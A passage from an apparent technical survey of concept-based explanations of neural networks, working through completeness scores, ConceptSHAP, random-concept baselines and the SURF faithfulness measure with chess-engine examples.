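TCAV can also miss concepts that matter only in combination. Bishops tend to be stronger than knights in open positions and weaker in closed ones. Imagine an engine that takes this to an extreme and cares about nothing else. One side has two bishops and the other has two knights. Let s be +1 if the position is open and −1 if it is closed, and let t be +1 if the player to move has the bishops and −1 if that player has the knights. The engine's evaluation is

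v = s × t.

The derivative of v with respect to s is t, which is positive in half of the positions if each side is equally likely to have the bishops. The TCAV score for openness is therefore 0.5, which the statistical test treats as no effect. The score for having the bishops is 0.5 for the same reason. An analyst who followed the procedure would discard both concepts, even though together they completely determine the evaluation, just as the switches determine the stairwell light.

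Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, argue that the underlying mistake is to score concepts separately. They tested a skin-cancer classifier on images to which they had added a circular border, like the view through a microscope. The border never appeared in the training images, so the classifier could not have learned to rely on it. But as they made the border more common in the test images of melanoma, a linear probe gave it increasing importance, up to 12% of the total for all the concepts. Chess concepts are also correlated with one another and with the result of the game, so similar false positives seem likely there.

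Their alternative, ICON, analyses all the concepts at once. It divides the variation in a layer's activations into a share for each concept, a share for the outcome the model predicts, and an unexplained remainder. Where concepts overlap, ICON credits the strongest one. In the same test, it gave the border less than 1% in the last two layers. It also shows the analyst when the list of concepts is inadequate, which separate probes can't do.

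The unexplained share in ICON is a share of the layer's activity, and much of that activity may have no effect on the decision. A chess network might encode the position of every pawn in a layer where only one pawn matters to the next move. Concepts could then explain most of the layer's activity but miss that pawn, or leave most of the activity unexplained and still account for the move completely. Explaining the activity is the same as explaining the decision only at the output itself. At the output, a standard regression method was slightly more accurate than ICON in tests on simulated images where Rane and colleagues knew the true importance of each concept.

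## Computing the completeness score

Researchers compute a completeness score by trying to recover the network's decision from the concept values. They usually start with the score that Yeh and colleagues defined, and several later proposals modify or respond to it.

### From concept values to a decision

The calculation needs a trained network, a concept vector for each concept, and a collection of inputs with known correct answers. It has five steps:

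1. Choose a layer and split the network there into h and g, as before.
2. Scale the activations and the concept vectors to length 1, and take the dot product of the activations with each concept vector. A large product means that the input is close to the concept.
3. Replace every product below a threshold β with zero, because a small product shows only that the input is not close to the concept. Rescale the list of products to length 1. This list, u(x), contains the concept values.
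4. Train a function D that takes u(x) and returns a full set of activations.
5. Feed those activations into g, which stays exactly as it was, and take the answer to which it gives the highest probability.

The surrogate is therefore g(D(u(x))). Suppose a layer has three activations, with values of 0.86, 0.29 and 0.43 in some chess position. The concept vector for "open file" points along the first activation, and the one for "knight outpost" points along the second. The products are then 0.86 and 0.29. With a threshold of 0.3, the second becomes zero, and rescaling turns the pair into (1, 0). D must produce three activations from these two numbers. Neither depends directly on the third activation, so D can only return whatever value works best, on average, in positions with an open file and no outpost. If g relies heavily on the third activation, the surrogate will often give the wrong answer.

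Yeh and colleagues kept g rather than training a new network to go straight from the concept values to the answer. This way, the score reflects the particular network they want to explain, and training only D takes much less computation. Their D is a small neural network with 500 hidden units, which is flexible enough that one has to check how much D itself contributes to the score.

For images, steps 2 and 3 run separately at each location. One layer of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, has 49 locations, so with four concepts D would receive 196 numbers. AlphaZero's layers have 256 activations for each of the 64 squares, so with six concepts D would receive 384 numbers. D's input therefore indicates whether each concept appears and roughly where.

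The threshold and the rescaling suit chess badly. The difference in material is positive when one side is ahead and negative when the other is, and the threshold would turn every negative value into zero. Rescaling removes information about size. In the example above, any position in which only the open file passes the threshold gives (1, 0), however strongly the activations point towards it. If material were the only concept to pass, being a pawn ahead could look the same as being a queen ahead. In their 2022 chapter, Yeh and colleagues use the plain dot products, without the threshold or rescaling, which seems better for chess. Another option is to give D the values from the concept's own function, such as Stockfish's king-safety score.

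A reviewer of the paper by Yeh and colleagues objected that the results depend on the number of concepts, the threshold, the layer and the design of D. The paper recommends starting with the layer nearest the output and moving back until the user is happy, which the reviewer considered very subjective. The reply satisfied the reviewer, but completeness scores are still hard to compare unless the researchers made these choices the same way.

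### Scaling the result

The surrogate's accuracy means little until one knows how well guessing would do and how well the model itself does. Yeh and colleagues define the completeness score as

η = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance),

where A_concepts is the accuracy of the surrogate with the best possible D, A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing and A_model is the accuracy of the original model.

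For example, suppose that each position in a test offers four candidate moves, and that a long engine search has established which one is best. Random guessing is right 25% of the time. The network finds the best move in 85% of positions, and the surrogate finds it in 61%. The score is

(0.61 − 0.25) / (0.85 − 0.25) = 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.60.

All three accuracies measure how often a move is correct, not how often the surrogate chooses the same move as the network. The score therefore doesn't show that the concepts explain 60% of the network's decisions.

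### Correct answers or the model's own choices

Suppose that the surrogate and the network choose the same move in 66% of the positions. In 58% they both find the best move, and in 8% they make the same mistake. To put this agreement on a scale from chance to full recovery, one replaces the model's accuracy with 1, because the model always agrees with itself:

(0.66 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.41 / 0.75 ≈ 0.55.

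The completeness score of 0.60 is close to the chance-corrected agreement of 0.55, but the difference could have been much larger. If the surrogate is 61% accurate and the network is 85% accurate, they could agree in anywhere from 46% to 76% of positions. The chance-corrected agreement could therefore range from 0.28 to 0.68, while the completeness score would still be 0.60.

A surrogate could even match the network's 85% accuracy, and so get a perfect completeness score, while making its mistakes in entirely different positions. The two would then agree only 70% of the time. The score can also exceed 1, so it can't be read as a share of the network's decisions. D learns from the correct answers, so it may correct some of the network's mistakes, and a surrogate with 88% accuracy would score 1.05.

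In *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024) argue for using the model's own predictions in place of the correct answers. Their example is a model that decides who gets a loan. Whether the applicants repay is irrelevant to how much their profession influenced the model's decision. Kůr and colleagues also measure how well the concepts recover the original outputs.

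Scoring the surrogate on agreement with the model's own decisions, rather than with correct answers, seems clearly right for explaining a chess engine. The engine's mistakes are decisions too, so an explanation that covers only its good moves is incomplete. Chess also has no answer key for most positions, so researchers would have to take correct answers from a stronger engine or from the results of games, and the score would then partly measure how well the surrogate plays. Using correct answers is more reasonable for a classifier that is nearly always right, because the surrogate's accuracy is then almost the same as its agreement with the classifier.

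### When one concept is missing

Yeh and colleagues use the exclusive-or example, the stairwell light from earlier, to show why one should score a set of concepts as a whole. A surrogate that knows every switch but one can only guess, so its accuracy is 50%. Chance is also 50%, and the model's accuracy is 100%, so the score is

(0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.

Someone could therefore correctly identify 19 out of 20 concepts and still have a score of 0.

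Another reviewer of the paper by Yeh and colleagues called this example pathological, because some of the concepts in a set usually provide some of the information. That objection is fair for most models. For example, if a chess engine castles whenever at least two of three independent conditions hold, each true half the time, a surrogate that knows one condition can predict the decision 75% of the time, for a score of 0.5.

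But the extreme case matters for how people respond to a low score. Yeh and colleagues suggest labelling more concepts that might be relevant. Someone who tries them one at a time and keeps only those that raise the score would reject each concept in the exclusive-or model unless all the others were already included. In the castling engine, adding a second condition doesn't raise the score either. The two known conditions agree half the time, which determines the engine's decision. When they disagree, the surrogate is right only half the time, so its overall accuracy is still 75%. A concept that doesn't raise the score when it is added may therefore be essential once another concept is included.

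### The original tests

Yeh and colleagues tested the score on three networks, using concepts that an algorithm found rather than ones people had named in advance. The algorithm trains the concept vectors and D together so that the surrogate predicts the correct answers as well as possible. The training also rewards concept vectors that lie close to the image patches or phrases most similar to them, and vectors that differ from one another. These rewards are meant to make the concepts easier for people to recognise.

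One network classified artificial images containing up to 15 kinds of shape. It had to answer 15 yes/no questions about each image, and the answers depended only on which of five particular shapes were present. One question, for example, was whether the image contained the second, third or fourth shape. The network was 99.9% accurate. The researchers used their algorithm and several others to find five concepts each, then showed people the ten patches closest to each concept vector and asked which shape the patches had in common. All eight people who judged the new algorithm's concepts identified all five relevant shapes. For the other methods, the average number identified was between 2.75 and 3.88. This is good evidence that the algorithm can find the right concepts when five clear ones exist.

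Another network sorted photographs into 50 kinds of animal, with an accuracy of about 90%. The algorithm found 70 concepts, and 53 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. One concept responded to grass and was important for recognising squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Yeh and colleagues report completeness above 0.9 across a wide range of settings for the bonuses. Chance accuracy with 50 classes is 2%, so a score of 0.9 means the surrogate was right for about 81% of the photographs.

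It is less certain whether people understood these concepts. Ten people saw four patches for a concept and chose which of three other patches belonged with them. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 60% for concepts from a simple clustering method and 27% for principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. Each figure comes from only 30 answers about three concepts, so the gap between 73% and 60% is four answers. Yeh and colleagues suggest that if the completeness score is high but the concepts make little sense to people, the network may be relying on something hard to explain.

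The third network judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, also with an accuracy of about 90%. Four concepts had a completeness of 0.97, so replacing everything in the layer with them reduced the accuracy by only about one percentage point. Two of the concepts responded to negative phrases. Words such as "worst" and "awful" were common in the phrases for one, and "not" and "too" in the phrases for the other. The other two concepts responded mostly to positive phrases.

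This high score is a poor guide to what to expect from chess concepts. The network only had to classify reviews as positive or negative, and a concept that detects negative phrases comes close to doing that by itself. D also received the concepts' values for every stretch of ten words, which is far more than four numbers per review. Most importantly, the algorithm optimized the concepts for a high score, whereas chess concepts such as material, mobility and king safety existed long before the engine, and nobody adjusted them to fit its activations.

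### Dividing the score between concepts

To measure how much each concept contributes to the completeness score, Yeh and colleagues use a method they call ConceptSHAP. It divides the score among the concepts using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort.

Suppose that material alone scores 0.40, king safety alone scores 0.10, and the two together score 0.60. If an analyst starts with material, it contributes 0.40 and king safety then adds 0.20. Starting with king safety, it contributes 0.10 and material then adds 0.50. ConceptSHAP averages over the two orders:

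- Material gets (0.40 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.45.
- King safety gets (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15.

The shares add up to 0.60. King safety's share is larger than its score alone because king safety is more useful when the surrogate also has material as an input.

With m concepts, the share of concept i is

sᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ η(S with i) − η(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other concepts, and |S| is the number of concepts in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the concepts in S come before concept i. The second is the amount by which concept i then raises the score.

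This is the only rule that satisfies all four of these conditions. The shares add up to the full score. Two concepts that always raise the score by the same amount get equal shares. A concept that never changes the score gets nothing. If two scores are added, each concept's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the two scores. Because of this last condition, if an analyst computes shares separately for openings, middlegames and endgames, the overall share of king safety is the average of its three shares, weighted by the number of positions in each phase.

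ConceptSHAP sensibly gives each of the m concepts in the exclusive-or model a share of 1/m, because whichever concept is added last raises the score from 0 to 1, and each is added last equally often. It is less helpful when the list contains near-duplicates. If an analyst adds a second definition of material that carries the same information as the first, the two split the credit. When either alone scores 0.40 and both together also score 0.40, each gets 0.20. A ranking of the shares would then make material look less important than before, although its importance to the engine has not changed. The Stockfish vocabulary would cause this problem because it contains many variants of the same terms.

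The calculation also requires a lot of computation, because the 53 animal concepts have about nine quadrillion subsets and in principle each needs its own D. Yeh and colleagues therefore estimate the shares with a regression.

A concept with a large share doesn't necessarily have a strong effect on individual outputs. When Yeh and colleagues added phrases typical of the "worst" and "awful" concept to film reviews, the network's average prediction fell from 0.516 to 0.103 (lower is more negative). Phrases typical of the "not" and "too" concept reduced it only to 0.364, yet this milder concept had the larger share, 0.306 compared with 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suggest that it helps with weakly negative reviews that the stronger concept misses.

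The other two concepts had shares of 0.174 and 0.141, so the four shares add up to 0.901, but they should add up to the completeness score of 0.97. Rounding can account for less than 0.01 of the gap, and the paper doesn't explain the rest. The regression or the separate training runs for D may have introduced errors, though four concepts have only 16 subsets to score.

The shares may instead divide the surrogate's raw accuracy, without subtracting chance, though this is only a conjecture. If the classifier's accuracy was 0.913 before rounding to 0.9, a completeness of 0.97 corresponds to a raw accuracy of 0.901, which matches the sum of the shares. Each share would then include 0.125 from guessing alone, and the concept with a share of 0.141 would add almost nothing beyond that.

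### Other measures of recovery

Accuracy is a coarse measure because it counts only whether the surrogate's top prediction is right, not how probable the surrogate rated it. In the castling example, the surrogate is right 75% of the time whether it is given one condition or two. But the second condition is a real improvement, because with it the surrogate predicts half of the positions with certainty and assigns a 50% probability in the rest.

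For an output that gives probabilities to moves, one can measure this improvement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of how far the surrogate's probabilities are from the network's. A score on the usual scale is

1 − (average divergence of the surrogate) / (average divergence of a baseline),

where the baseline could give equal probability to every legal move. If the castling engine has only two options, castling or not, this score is 0.19 with one condition, 0.50 with two and 1 with all three.

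The value head gives a single number, so the natural measure is the size of the error. Yeh and colleagues replace accuracy with squared error in a version of their score that they use for a theoretical result. The equivalent for recovering the value head's own output is the r² used earlier for probes, with the network's evaluation in place of the concept. Suppose an engine's evaluations have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the surrogate's root-mean-square error is 0.3. The score is then 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64.

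Kůr and colleagues report the error itself rather than converting it into a score, so an error of 0.3 is hard to judge without knowing how much the evaluations vary.

For one yes/no concept and one yes/no decision, no training is necessary. Feng and colleagues prove that the best surrogate's agreement with the model is

½ + ½ Σ |E[f | c]| × P(c),

where the sum runs over the two values of the concept c, the decision f is +1 for yes and −1 for no, E[f | c] is the average decision for that value of the concept and P(c) is how often the value occurs.

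Suppose the king is under attack in 40% of positions, and the engine castles in 90% of those and 30% of the others. The average decisions are 0.8 and −0.4, so the agreement is ½ + ½(0.8 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.78. We can check this by counting. The best surrogate predicts castling only when the king is under attack, so it is right in 90% of those positions and 70% of the others, which gives 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.78.

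The score also depends on the choice of chance level. Suppose that the engine castles in 80% of positions whether or not the king is under attack. A surrogate that always predicts castling has an agreement of 0.80. If chance is set at 50%, the chance-corrected score is 0.60, even though the concept is irrelevant. With unbalanced decisions, the zero point should therefore be the accuracy of always predicting the most common decision.

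Counting also works, in principle, for longer lists of yes/no concepts. The best surrogate chooses the engine's most common decision for each combination of values. But 20 concepts have more than a million combinations, so most combinations would never occur in a sample of 100,000 positions. The surrogate has to predict decisions for those from similar combinations, so researchers train a function instead of counting.

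Feng and colleagues use their framework to distinguish completeness from TCAV. Completeness depends on how reliably the model's decision follows from the concept, which is a question of whether the concept is sufficient. They connect TCAV to how often the concept is present when the decision is positive, and so to whether it is necessary. In chess, for example, being in check is necessary for being checkmated but far from sufficient, because most checks are not mate. Their proof for TCAV covers only an averaged version of the score at the last layer, for a model whose decision is positive only when the activations point almost exactly in one direction.

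### How much of the activations the concepts cover

Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst, in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*, apply the word "completeness" to the activations rather than the decision. They object that a set of concepts can recover the output while covering only a small part of what the layer represents. Their measure is

κ = (variance of the activations within the span of the concept vectors) / (total variance of the activations).

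The span contains every direction formed by combining the concept vectors. For example, if there are three activations and the concept vectors lie along the first two, κ is those two activations' share of the total variance.

κ was measured for three systems that manage internet traffic. The concepts were terms a network engineer would use, such as "increasing packet loss".

| System | Number of concepts | Share of variance covered (κ) |
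|---|---|---|
| Choosing the quality of a video stream | 16 | 13.33% |
| Controlling congestion | 8 | 8.65% |
| Detecting denial-of-service attacks | 10 | 12.67% |

Niedermayer and colleagues attribute these low figures to the number of dimensions, which was 3,096 in each case. They therefore also keep only the directions with the most variance, and find how many they can include with the concepts still covering practically everything. By this measure, the concepts cover the directions that hold about 58% to 76% of the variance, and the paper calls the sets moderately or substantially complete.

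This second result is much weaker than it looks. The method reduces the activations to eight directions, then reduces the concept vectors to the same eight. Almost any eight vectors, including random ones, would then span the reduced space and cover all of its variance. The figure of 76% for congestion control, which has eight concepts, may therefore be little more than the share of variance in the eight largest directions. It provides almost no evidence about whether the network represents "increasing packet loss".

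Even a sound measure of coverage would share ICON's limitation, since much of a layer's activity may not affect the decision. Suppose one activation has a variance of 99 and no effect on the output, while another has a variance of 1 and determines it. A concept vector along the first covers 99% of the variance but has a completeness of 0, while a vector along the second covers 1% and has a completeness of 1. Niedermayer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may miss features that vary little but are critical to the decision. Their objection to Yeh and colleagues' score is reasonable if the goal is to know everything a layer contains, but ignoring activity that doesn't affect the decision is an advantage when the goal is to explain that decision.

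### From rebuilt activations to recovered decisions

Coverage does guarantee something when it is nearly total. If D can rebuild the activations exactly from the concept values, then feeding them into g must give the original output. In 2026, Kůr and colleagues worked out what follows when the rebuilt activations are only approximately right. They compare three errors, each a root mean square over the inputs:

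- The **reconstruction error** is the distance between the original activations and the ones that D rebuilds.
- The **fidelity error** is the distance between the original output and the output that g gives for the rebuilt activations.
- The **incompleteness** is the distance between the original output and the best prediction that any function could make from the concept values.

They prove that

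incompleteness ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

The first inequality holds because rebuilding the activations and applying g is one way to predict the output from the concept values, so the best way must be at least as good. In the second, L is the Lipschitz constant of g, the largest factor by which g can magnify a difference between two sets of activations. If L is 5, an error of 0.1 in the activations can change the output by at most 0.5.

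How close the output error comes to this limit depends on the direction of the activation error. If the output is g = 3z₁ + 4z₂, then L is 5. If D gets z₁ wrong by 0.06 and z₂ by 0.08, the activations are off by 0.1 and the output is off by 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5, which equals the limit. If the errors are 0.08 and −0.06, the activations are again off by 0.1, but the output error is 0.24 − 0.24 = 0.

Kůr and colleagues tested the bound on ResNet-50, an image classifier, with 5, 25 or 50 concepts from each of five discovery methods. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth at an earlier point. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that had little effect on the output, and at the earlier point some errors at different locations in the image also cancelled out.

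They then looked for better ways to predict the output from the same concept values, without rebuilding the activations. The best they found reduced the error by at most about 9%. This suggests that Yeh and colleagues lose little by keeping g, at least for concepts that an algorithm chose for rebuilding the activations, though a function that nobody tried might do better.

The bound is less useful for a short list of chess terms. Its proof also works for concepts that people define, if someone trains a D for them, but no D could accurately rebuild 16,384 activations from six numbers, so the limit would be very high. The Lipschitz constant is also hard to calculate when several layers remain before the output, and multiplying the layers' constants can greatly overestimate it. A high limit is compatible with any amount of incompleteness, including none, so the bound can show that a set of concepts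 is nearly complete but never that it is incomplete.

### When the contributions add up to the output

ConceptSHAP divides a score for a whole collection of decisions among concepts. A chess player looking at one position would rather know how much of the engine's evaluation comes from material and how much from king safety. Kůr and colleagues consider three ways to calculate such contributions: adding each concept to an empty baseline, removing each from the full set, or multiplying each concept's value by the output's sensitivity to it.

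All three give the same answer if the output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the concept values. The contributions and the constant then add up exactly to the rebuilt model's output, and to the original model's output if the reconstruction is exact. In the tests on ResNet-50, four of the five methods met the weighted-sum condition, and their sums matched the rebuilt model's class scores almost perfectly. But those scores typically differed from the original model's by about 6.

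A value head that compresses its result into the range from −1 to 1 does not meet the condition. Suppose the network compresses with the hyperbolic tangent, and material contributes 0.8 and king safety 0.6 before compression. The evaluation is then tanh(1.4) ≈ 0.89. Adding each concept separately to a baseline of zero raises the evaluation by 0.66 and 0.54, a total of 1.20, which is above the network's maximum of 1. Removing each concept separately from the full set lowers the evaluation by 0.35 and 0.22, a total of 0.57.

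Kůr and colleagues also prove an upper bound on this kind of discrepancy, based on how sharply the output curves. In their tests with a curved D, the bound on the total error was hundreds of times larger than the actual error, so it has little practical use. For the value head, an analyst can instead report the contributions before the compression, where they add up to 1.4, or average each concept's contribution to the final output over the two orders, as ConceptSHAP does. Averaging gives 0.51 for material and 0.38 for king safety, which restores the total of 0.89.

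## Checking that the score is not inflated

A flexible surrogate can get a high completeness score even with meaningless concepts. To check for this, an analyst can replace the vectors for "open file", "knight outpost" and so on with random directions, train D in the same way and compute the score again.

### Why random directions can score well

Suppose that a layer has two activations, z₁ and z₂, and that the random directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The "concept values" are then

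a = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ and b = 0.8z₁ − 0.6z₂.

Neither a nor b means anything in chess, but D can use them to rebuild both activations exactly, because z₁ = 0.6a + 0.8b and z₂ = 0.8a − 0.6b. The score is therefore 1. In general, the values along d random directions are almost certain to determine all d activations.

A smaller number of directions recovers part of the output. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, consider an output that is a weighted sum of d activations, with weights w. They prove that if a linear surrogate receives k random directions, its average squared error is at most

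λ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²

when k is less than d, and zero otherwise. Here λ is the variance of the activations in the direction where they vary most, and ‖w‖ is the length of w.

If the activations vary equally in every direction, the error equals this limit and the surrogate recovers a share k/d of the output's variance. Six random directions among AlphaZero's 16,384 activations would then recover almost none of it. But if D receives concept values for each square separately, as in Yeh and colleagues' method for images, d is the number of activations per square, which is 256. With 128 random directions at every square, the score would be about 0.5.

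Real activations don't vary equally, and this can make random directions more informative. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that if the activations all lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, m random directions are enough. They give an explicit formula for the activations,

z = U(PU)⁺c,

where c is the list of concept values, the rows of P are the random directions, the columns of U are perpendicular directions that span the subspace, and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which here undoes the multiplication by PU. Schut and colleagues counted 7,857 independent directions in AlphaZero's activations for human games, so about that many random directions would determine every activation in those positions. Far fewer might be enough to recover the move.

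Turning the values into yes/no answers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) had a model predict whether a digit was odd or even, given only which side of several random boundaries the image fell on. Its predictions improved as the researchers added boundaries, and improved more when the model received a probability for each boundary instead of a yes or no.

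The effect can be large. Schmalwasser and colleagues built classifiers that decide using only a list of concept values, and used a standard set of photographs in 100 classes. Classifiers using concepts from common sources did only slightly better than those using the same number of random directions.

The gap is wider when each decision can use only a few concepts. On a collection with ten classes, Srivastava and colleagues reached 67.6% accuracy with five random directions per class and 88.6% with five of their own concepts. Averaged over limits from 5 to 30 per class, accuracy was 77.5% with random directions and still 88.6% with their own concepts. Even 67.6% somewhat overstates how well five random directions perform, because training could pick the most useful ones for each class from a pool of 1,024. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) also found that limiting the number of concepts in use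 generally lowered the accuracy achieved with random concepts.

A trained surrogate can also hide a mismatch between concept vectors and their names. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested concept vectors on artificial images of single objects, such as a red striped square, for which they knew the correct rule for turning concepts into classes. They had learned the vectors from images that looked quite different. On the objects, the vectors identified concepts correctly only 77% of the time, yet a classifier trained on their output was 100% accurate. When they replaced the trained classifier with the correct rule, accuracy fell to 21%. The trained classifier had learned to use whatever information the output contained, and D will do the same with a vector called "king safety", even if the vector mostly reflects something else.

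### A test with a known answer

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) tested the measures themselves. They built three explanations of one network that classifies photographs of 101 kinds of object, so that they knew in advance which explanation was best.

The network's final layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of activations. In the perfect explanation, each class has one concept vector, which points in the same direction as the class's weight vector. The concept's importance is the magnitude of that weight vector. Multiplying the concept value by its importance gives the class's score exactly, apart from a constant that the network adds. The second explanation keeps the concept vectors but replaces the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1. The third also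 replaces the concept vectors with random ones.

Kumar and Ahuja applied three measures to these explanations. One trains a map from concept values to activations, following Yeh and colleagues. Another, from a concept-discovery method called ICE, rebuilds the activations with a fixed formula. The third is their own, SURF (short for "surrogate faithfulness"), which trains nothing. It predicts the score of class i as

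ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ cᵢₖ(x),

where cᵢₖ(x) is the value of that class's k-th concept for input x and αᵢₖ is the concept's importance. It then adds the network's own constant.

SURF reports two errors, averaged over N inputs. With C classes, the error in the class scores is

(1/NC) Σₓ Σᵢ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|,

and the error in the probabilities is

(1/2N) Σₓ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|,

where yᵢ and pᵢ come from the network and ŷᵢ and p̂ᵢ from the surrogate. The probability error runs from 0 to 1. For example, if a chess network gives three moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the error is ½(0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2.

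The table shows how often each surrogate's top class matched the network's, with the probability error in brackets.

| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained map | 9.0% (0.865) | 9.0% (0.865) | 97.6% (0.125) |
| Fixed reconstruction | 100% (0.000) | 100% (0.000) | 3.3% (0.882) |
| SURF | 100% (0.000) | 97.5% (0.862) | 1.3% (0.883) |

With the trained map, the meaningless explanation scores far better than the perfect one. The fixed reconstruction gives the same result for correct and random importances because it doesn't use the importances. Only SURF ranks all three explanations correctly, but the test favors it because its surrogate has the same form as the network's final layer and so was bound to reproduce the perfect explanation.

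The 9.0% understates the true completeness of the perfect explanation. Yeh and colleagues' score uses the best possible map D, and a simple linear map could recover every class score from these concept values, so the training must have failed to find a good one. Kumar and Ahuja also trained the map to minimise the absolute error in the class scores, and agreement was then about 6% for all three explanations.

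The test also changes the original method. Kumar and Ahuja explain in a supplement that the map computes each class's score from that class's concept value alone, whereas Yeh and colleagues' D receives all the concept values together. This makes the 97.6% puzzling, because the map can't combine the 101 random directions to rebuild the activations. Perhaps photographs of the same class have such similar activations that even one random direction gives them nearly the same value, which the map can learn to recognise. The paper doesn't settle this. Its result is good evidence that a trained map can give a badly misleading ranking, but it doesn't show how much random concepts would inflate a score that uses the original definition.

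### Seven methods under SURF

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods that find concepts automatically, with five concepts per class and the same classifier.

| Method | How it finds concepts | Same top class | Probability error | Class-score error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | Main directions of variation in the activations | 0.2% | 0.932 | 3.40 |
| ICE | Splits activations into parts that only add | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 |
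| CRAFT | Does the same, then splits the parts again | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 |
| ConceptSHAP | Maximises Yeh and colleagues' completeness score | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 |
| MCD | Groups of directions rather than single ones | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 |
| HU-MCD | MCD applied to segments of the image | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Rebuilds activations from a few concepts at a time | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 |

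ICE chooses the network's top class 98.9% of the time but has a probability error of 0.628. Similarly, a chess policy head could give a recapture a probability of 90% while the surrogate gave it 27% and every other move less. Both would rank the recapture first, but the surrogate's probabilities would make an obvious choice look close. CRAFT agrees with the network on 90.6% of the images, but its probability error is almost as high as the 0.883 for fully random concepts.

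Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful to the network. That is fair if the importances are supposed to be weights in a sum of the concept values, but several methods' importances were not designed for this. ICE uses TCAV scores, which ignore the size of an effect, and ConceptSHAP uses shares of the completeness score. A large error may therefore come from unsuitable importances rather than missing concepts. Fitting new weights to the same concept values would help to show which is the cause.

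As Kumar and Ahuja added concepts, CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one error measure. The best possible surrogate couldn't get worse with more concepts, because it can ignore a useless one, but SURF has to use every concept with the importance that the method assigned.

The sparse autoencoder did best on both errors, but this doesn't show that its concepts mean anything to people. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions left partly random. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and the trained ones 0.90. In a test of editing the network's behaviour, the random versions scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. On artificial data with known features, three of four designs found only 7–9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the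 variance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that an untrained autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones on one existing measure.

### Information carried and what a reader can work out

Defenders of the trained map can reply that it answers a different question. Yeh and colleagues ask whether the concept values contain the information that determines the output. If they do, a surrogate should be free to extract it in any way, because a weak surrogate would wrongly suggest that the information is missing. Kumar and Ahuja ask whether someone who reads the explanation could work out the output. They argue that a complex surrogate only moves the difficulty, because the reader still doesn't know how the concepts lead to the decision.

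Both questions are reasonable, and they can have very different answers for the same concepts. The second matters more to a chess player who wants to learn from an engine. The first matters more to someone asking whether the engine uses anything beyond human vocabulary, provided that the surrogate isn't doing the chess calculations itself.

A weighted sum is only a rough stand-in for what a reader can work out. The imaginary engine from earlier prefers bishops in open positions and knights in closed ones. Any club player could apply that rule, but a weighted sum of "open position" and "has the bishops" recovers none of the engine's evaluation. Conversely, nobody could compute a weighted sum of 200 concepts in their head.

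Showing the reader only the largest terms doesn't solve this. Srivastava and colleagues took three earlier classifiers that decide through concepts and kept only the five concepts with the largest weights for each class. Between 49% and 98% of the predictions changed. For their own classifier, trained to use about five concepts per class, only 0.12% changed.

SURF also applies in fewer places than the trained map, because it requires a single linear layer between the concepts and the output. Kumar and Ahuja leave earlier layers to future work. In an AlphaZero-type network, an analyst could use SURF on the last step of the value head, before the network compresses the value to between −1 and 1. It would not work for king-safety vectors from the middle of the network, because many non-linear layers follow. An analyst can still fit a weighted sum of the concept values to the output there, as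 McGrath and colleagues did with six concepts, but the weights of this simple surrogate describe the fit rather than the network's own calculation.

### When the score is too low

The failed map in Kumar and Ahuja's test shows that a score can also be too low. An analyst can check for this by giving D a set of values that must be sufficient, such as the layer's full activations. If the score isn't close to 1, the problem is in D's training. A flexible D may also have too few positions to learn from, and will then do well on the training positions and badly on new ones.

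The concept vectors may come from the wrong kind of position. Schmalwasser and colleagues' vectors were 98% accurate on the images they came from and 77% accurate on the objects. To predict such failures, they trained a classifier on the network's activations to distinguish the two collections. Across pairs of collections, the vectors transferred worse when the collections were easier to distinguish, with a correlation above 0.9. The check doesn't require concept labels for the new collection. A chess analyst could use it before applying vectors learned from puzzles to ordinary games.

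Errors in the concept labels matter most when they are systematic. Schmalwasser and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels at random, and the resulting vectors were still 98% accurate. Labels from an image-and-text model produced vectors that were only 56% accurate, which they attribute to mistakes that followed patterns in the images. A handwritten chess function also makes systematic mistakes. If its definition of a knight outpost is wrong for knights on the edge of the board, it will be wrong there every time.

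### A procedure for chess concepts

These checks suggest the following procedure for an engine:

1. **Hold out whole games.** Train the surrogate on some games and test it on others. Neighbouring positions in a game are nearly identical, so splitting a game between the two sets lets the surrogate score well by remembering it.
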